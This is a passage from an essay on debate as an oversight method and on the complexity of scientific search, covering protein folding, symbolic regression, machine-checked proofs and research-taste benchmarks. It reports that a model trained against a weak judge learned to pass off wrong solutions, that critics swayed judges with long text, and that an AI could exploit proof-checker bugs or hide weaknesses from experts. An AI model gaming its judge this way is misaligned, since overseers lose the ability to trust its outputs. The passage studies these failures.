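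People can also make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore states its guarantees in terms of two error rates that have to be measured: how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, debate still needs, among other things, good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour.

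### Experiments with human and model judges

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (November 2026) that debate gave a model judge little or no help in detecting sabotaged AI research.

Results with human judges are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read an exchange, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, the comparison condition, one copy argued for a single statement, possibly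 the false one, and answered the judge's questions.

| Judge | Exchange | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

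The changes for consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 were not statistically significant. The people in the debate condition started below 50%, so they would have improved somewhat even by guessing again at random. Their final accuracy is still low for someone who has to supervise a powerful system. People who were at least 85% confident afterwards were right 75% of the time, so confidence helped to identify the better answers.

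Human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, but the samples were small.

Training with debate instead aims to stop a model from learning tricks that fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward and never using the correct answers. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions, and the judge read the criticism before deciding.

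Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. More importantly, the model trained without the critic later learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell, while the judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic. But without a length limit, critics won almost every debate by swaying the judge with long criticisms. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. An opponent can therefore exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as expose the other side's mistakes.

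Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and acted as critic, and the weaker one judged. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for two, on a score that equally weights recognizing right and wrong solutions. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it.

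Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in that experiment, although in theory debate gets its power from having many rounds. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge.

Carro and colleagues summarize experiments from 2022 to 2024, which mostly found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Results were mixed when the judge had the same information. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had created a similar gap with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a liar chose the pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and 74.4%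 if it did not.

### Where the opponent helps the overseer

The original inference used PSPACE to describe how hard it is to beat an opponent. In debate, PSPACE describes which claims a limited judge can verify, so a larger class means the judge can verify more. Bob, one of the debaters, protects the judge by responding to everything the other debater, Alice, says. If Bob plays perfectly, Alice has no winning defence of a false claim, however much computing power she has.

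The class measures only computation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people may consist mainly of facts it has learned about the world that they have not. Debate can establish such a fact only if the debaters can show the judge evidence for it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss whose result nobody ever reveals, about which no debate can be useful. If Alice and Bob disagree about whether a new compound is toxic, a good debate may narrow the question to a single experiment, but someone still has to run it.

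## Protein folding, natural laws and mathematical proofs

The original inference puts science on the easy side of the comparison, alongside Sudoku. This is correct only if there is a fast test for a proposed answer. Science would then be a search for some x that makes R(x) true, where R is the test, with no "for every" quantifier and no opponent.

Predicting a protein's shape, finding an equation that fits data and proving a theorem all come close to this form. All three are NP-hard in general, yet programs now do them with considerable success, mostly on inputs quite unlike those in the hardness proofs.

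### Protein folding on a grid

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In the 1980s the biophysicist Ken Dill proposed a simple model of folding, the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model, with only two kinds of amino acid: H, which avoids water, and P, which does not. Each amino acid occupies its own cell of a grid, and consecutive ones are in neighbouring cells. Two H's form a contact if they are in neighbouring cells but not next to each other in the chain. The best fold is the one with the most contacts, because it shelters the H's from water.

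Take the chain HHPPHH on a flat square grid. It has 36 possible shapes, if rotations and mirror images count as the same shape. A straight chain has no contacts. The best shape is a hairpin, which runs to the right along the top row and comes back along the bottom:

| H (1st) | H (2nd) | P (3rd) |
|---|---|---|
| H (6th) | H (5th) | P (4th) |

The 1st and 6th amino acids touch, and so do the 2nd and 5th. None of the other 35 shapes has two contacts. A program can easily try all 36, but a chain of 100 amino acids has about 4 × 10⁴¹ shapes.

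The decision problem is whether a given chain has a fold with at least k contacts. A drawing of the fold is a certificate because its contacts are easy to count, so the problem is in NP. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that it is NP-complete on a three-dimensional grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues, including Papadimitriou, proved the same for a two-dimensional one. Berger and Leighton encoded the problem of packing items of different sizes into boxes of limited capacity as a chain that can gather all its H's into a perfect cube only if the items fit.

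The theorem covers chains of any length and sequence, and applies only to finding the best fold. An approximate answer is much easier to find. In 1995, William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already described a fast algorithm that always achieves at least a quarter of the maximum number of contacts on a flat grid, and at least three eighths in three dimensions.

### Why AlphaFold works

Many real proteins fold in less than a second. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a protein could not find its shape by trying every possible one, so something about its sequence must guide it there. Natural selection is a good explanation for why proteins have such sequences. A chain that folds slowly, or into a different shape each time, is usually of little use to a cell and may harm it. Most random sequences of amino acids have no stable shape, and a cell would be unlikely to keep a sequence that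 could fold only by solving a hard packing problem.

AlphaFold, which DeepMind presented in 2020, compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species instead of simulating the folding. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other mutates to match. Pairs that tend to change together are therefore probably close to each other in the fold. A neural network uses these clues to predict the three-dimensional structure. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and published over the previous five decades.

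In a blind test that year, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100. A score around 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, and it often predicts the normal shape for a protein with a mutation that would prevent folding. AlphaFold relies on regularities among proteins that evolved, so there is no reason to expect it to handle Berger and Leighton's chains.

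If P ≠ NP, the 1998 theorem rules out a fast method that finds the best HP fold for every sequence, but biologists never needed one. Anyone who concluded from the theorem that computers would be unable to predict protein structures would have been badly wrong.

### Designing new proteins

Protein designers have more freedom than people who predict structures, because they can choose which protein to make and avoid any sequences that are hard to fold.

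General-purpose language models can now do part of this work, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed in November 2026. The models used reasoning and ordinary programming tools to design the proteins. To make a small protein that attaches to a receptor called IL-7Rα, for example, a model first proposed how the two might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the laboratory results:

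| What the models designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound to their target |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| New sequences for fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The small proteins are the hardest of these tasks. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, but specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, succeeded 19% of the time in its original paper, though on different targets. On a computer benchmark, OpenAI's latest internal model scored 43.7% and RFdiffusion scored 27.8%, with GPT-6.2 slightly below RFdiffusion.

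A success rate of one in ten is useful when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs. But the test is an experiment that takes time and money, not a quick calculation, and turning a protein that binds into a drug would also require clinical trials.

### Finding a law in data

Suppose a camera takes a picture of a wheel once a second, and in each picture the wheel is a quarter turn further clockwise. The wheel may be making a quarter turn every second, one and a quarter turns, or three quarters of a turn in the other direction. Each is a different law of motion, and all of them fit the pictures perfectly, so sharper pictures would not help to tell them apart.

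A complicated system may have 50 such rotations at once. With only three candidates for each, there are 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³. Most may be impossible as physical laws, for example because they imply negative probabilities. In *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP hard* (2012), Toby Cubitt, Jens Eisert and Michael Wolf proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any combination gives a valid law. Their proof, which works for both classical and quantum systems, encodes a version of SAT in the choice of how many whole turns each rotation makes between snapshots.

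The proof assumes that the law does not change over time and depends only on the system's current state. The scientist receives snapshots taken at fixed intervals, and the difficulty grows with the number of possible states. Cubitt and his colleagues give an efficient algorithm for any fixed number of states.

A scientist in the laboratory can often change the problem by taking pictures more frequently. At ten pictures a second, a wheel that makes a quarter turn per second moves nine degrees between pictures. Under the rival explanations, it would have to make nearly a full turn, or more, in a tenth of a second, which the scientist may be able to rule out. The theorem applies to a fixed set of data, so it does not cover doing a better experiment.

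Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved a similar result in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022). Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Their proof needs only one data point and one operation, addition. If the data point has a = 6, b = 10 and c = 15, and the formula has to give 31, then a + b + c fits. If it has to give 29, no formula works, however many times it repeats the three variables. This is the problem of paying an exact amount with coins of given values, which is NP-complete when there can be many values and very large numbers.

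A formula that fits one data point is hardly a law of nature, and more data would make this particular problem easy. If a formula adds p copies of a, q copies of b and r copies of c, three suitable data points give three linear equations for p, q and r. Richer sets of operations are harder to deal with, but scientists have other advantages. The laws they look for are often short. Kepler's third law, for instance, relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year:

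| Planet | Distance (Earth = 1) | Year (Earth = 1) | log(year) / log(distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 1.50 |

The year is therefore the distance to the power 3/2. A computer could find a law this short by brute force, even without the idea of taking logarithms, because there are only about 111 million formulas of at most eight symbols from a set of ten.

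The program AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, found all 100 formulas they took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Earlier software had found 71. AI Feynman breaks a problem into smaller ones by looking for features that are common in physics, such as symmetry and consistent units. The test was generous because the authors knew that a short formula existed in every case. The known laws of physics may also reflect a selection effect. If some parts of nature follow long and irregular laws, those laws are probably missing from the textbooks because nobody has found them.

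### Short proofs and Gödel's letter

Mathematics best fits the description of science as an NP search. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols, where n counts towards the size of the input, is in NP because the proof serves as a certificate that a program can check line by line. The problem is also NP-hard, because a SAT formula has a solution exactly when the statement "this formula has a solution" has a short proof, which consists of the solution and a check that it works.

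Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the problem is undecidable without the limit on length. If a program halts, a full record of its run proves that it halts, so a method for deciding which statements have proofs would also decide which programs halt, which is impossible. It follows that even the shortest proofs of some short theorems are extraordinarily long. If a computable function of a theorem's length limited the length of its shortest proof, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that limit.

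In March 1956, fifteen years before Cook's theorem, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to von Neumann to ask how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n. If the number grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible. Von Neumann was dying of cancer, and no reply is known.

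In modern terms, Gödel asked about a stronger version of P = NP. Nobody has found the machine he had in mind, but AI systems now do much of the work he wanted it to do.

### About 4,000 open problems

For its release of 6 October 2026, OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break down the results as they stood four days later:

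| Outcome | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Problems with a published result | 372, or about 9% of those tried |
| Solved completely | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% of the 372 |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% of the 372 |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Other proofs that needed repairs | 14 |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. In August, OpenAI had released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results all had Lean proofs. Finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing in total.

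The share of problems solved can't be compared with anything in complexity theory. Mathematicians had failed to solve any of the 4,000 problems, but that doesn't make them hard in the sense of NP-completeness. The problems the model failed to solve aren't necessarily the hardest, either. Some may need more than a few hours of computing, and some may have no proof from the usual axioms.

Fame is also a poor guide to how hard a proof is to find by search. The RSA-2048 number from the last section has a factor that would fit in a few lines of text. Anyone who had the factor could prove in one step that it divides the number, but nobody has published it. The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics until it was proved last month, and its formal proof is enormous.

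### Proofs that only machines have read

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Treating each number x as prime with probability 1/ln x gives a simple estimate of how many primes there are below n. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is never wrong by much more than √n. Below n = 10²⁴ there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes. One of OpenAI's October results limited the error to roughly n^(7/8), or 10²¹ here, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹².

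On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers the original hypothesis and many related ones. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's models, which produced 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to read them all. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to work out the ideas for themselves.

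Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction by then, while several without one had. *OpenAI Math Collection* records that OpenAI warned, in its notes on the October release, that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems. So the proof checker is a far better overseer than a person who reads a plausible argument, but it isn't perfect. Past versions of Lean have had bugs that allowed a proof of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to "prove" something false. He sees no sign of this in the Riemann proof. Such an attack would be a search for an input that makes a known, fixed program accept a false claim. The search would have no opponent, and anybody could practise it on their own computer.

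A proof can also be correct but of little use to people. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are NP-hard even to approximate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central construction as "alien craziness".

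In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Its running time is proportional to the size of the input, a speed researchers had tried for decades to reach without using randomness. Aaronson quotes the three as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas with minimal human help. They checked its argument, then simplified it so that other people could read it.

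### Research without a quick check

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. Much research has no fast test R. It may take decades to see whether a scientist asked a good question, and experts may still disagree then. Without a test or an agreed list of right answers, there is no decision problem, so we can't use a complexity class to describe how hard such work is. We can find out how well AI systems do it only by comparing them with people.

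They seem to be best at designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so the model's own programming ability didn't affect its score. At least two human experts tried each problem, and their best attempt set the standard. A model that reached the expert's score with half as much computing time for its experiments counted as twice as efficient.

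Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is rough because there were only eight problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so recent models have apparently become much faster at reaching a given result. Their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

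TasteVal gave every model its research problem, so it did not test whether models choose good ones. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tried to measure this in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a method for answering it. Doctoral students and AI models then compared the proposals with summaries of published papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which.

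GPT-4's methods beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons, but nearly all the 2026 models did better than he did. This may be partly because many of the papers are decades old and standards for such methods have risen. The graders still mostly preferred Snyder's questions, but the human graders did not agree with one another about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality in their field may not be a fixed standard that a model could learn to meet.

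Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to avoid this problem in AI safety research by using only comparisons on which experienced researchers felt sure and tended to agree. This left 92 pairs of research proposals. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, this is only modest evidence that the model has any skill at the task.

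Tests of this kind are relevant to deception as well as to science. If expert opinion is the only measure of a research proposal, a system trained on those opinions could learn to hide weaknesses where experts tend to miss them, much as the mathematics model trained without a critic learned to fool its judge.

Results on whole jobs fall between those on experiments and those on choosing questions. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including planning research projects. The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though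 the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone hoping to use them to judge research. Fable 5.2's lead over the best October models suggests some of these weaknesses may not last long.

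### Diseases that evolve

Nature does change in response to some of what scientists do. A new antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a patient, the few resistant ones multiply, and the doctor must choose another drug. Cancers, HIV and malaria parasites evolve resistance in the same way. To the doctor, this looks like a game with alternating moves.

Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria. One in 100 million resists drug A, and one in 100 million resists drug B, independently.

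| Treatment | What happens |
|---|---|
| A first, then B | About ten bacteria survive A and grow back to a billion, of which about ten also resist B |
| A and B together | The chance that even one bacterium resists both is about one in ten million |

This is why doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once. Mutations occur at random, and selection favours whatever survives the current drugs, regardless of which drugs come next. A doctor who knows the mutation rates is therefore planning against chance rather than against an opponent looking for flaws in the plan, even though the disease reacts to every treatment. That planning can still be PSPACE-hard when the description of the disease is compact.

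Tuomas Sandholm, who built the poker program Libratus with Noam Brown, proposed in 2015 that doctors should exploit this short-sightedness as they would a weak player's. One method for cancer is to stop the drug once the tumour has shrunk and resume it when the tumour has grown back. Cancer cells that are still sensitive to the drug then survive and compete with the resistant ones. Jingsong Zhang, Robert Gatenby and colleagues tried this on 11 men with advanced prostate cancer and reported in 2017 that the disease stayed under control for a median of at least 27 months, compared with about 16 months under standard treatment. The men received less than half the usual amount of the drug. The trial was small and not randomized, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

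Evolution may also face computational limits. Artem Kaznatcheev argued in 2019 that in some environments, a population would need exponentially many generations to reach a point where no single mutation could improve it. A disease in such an environment would keep changing throughout treatment without reaching its best defence.
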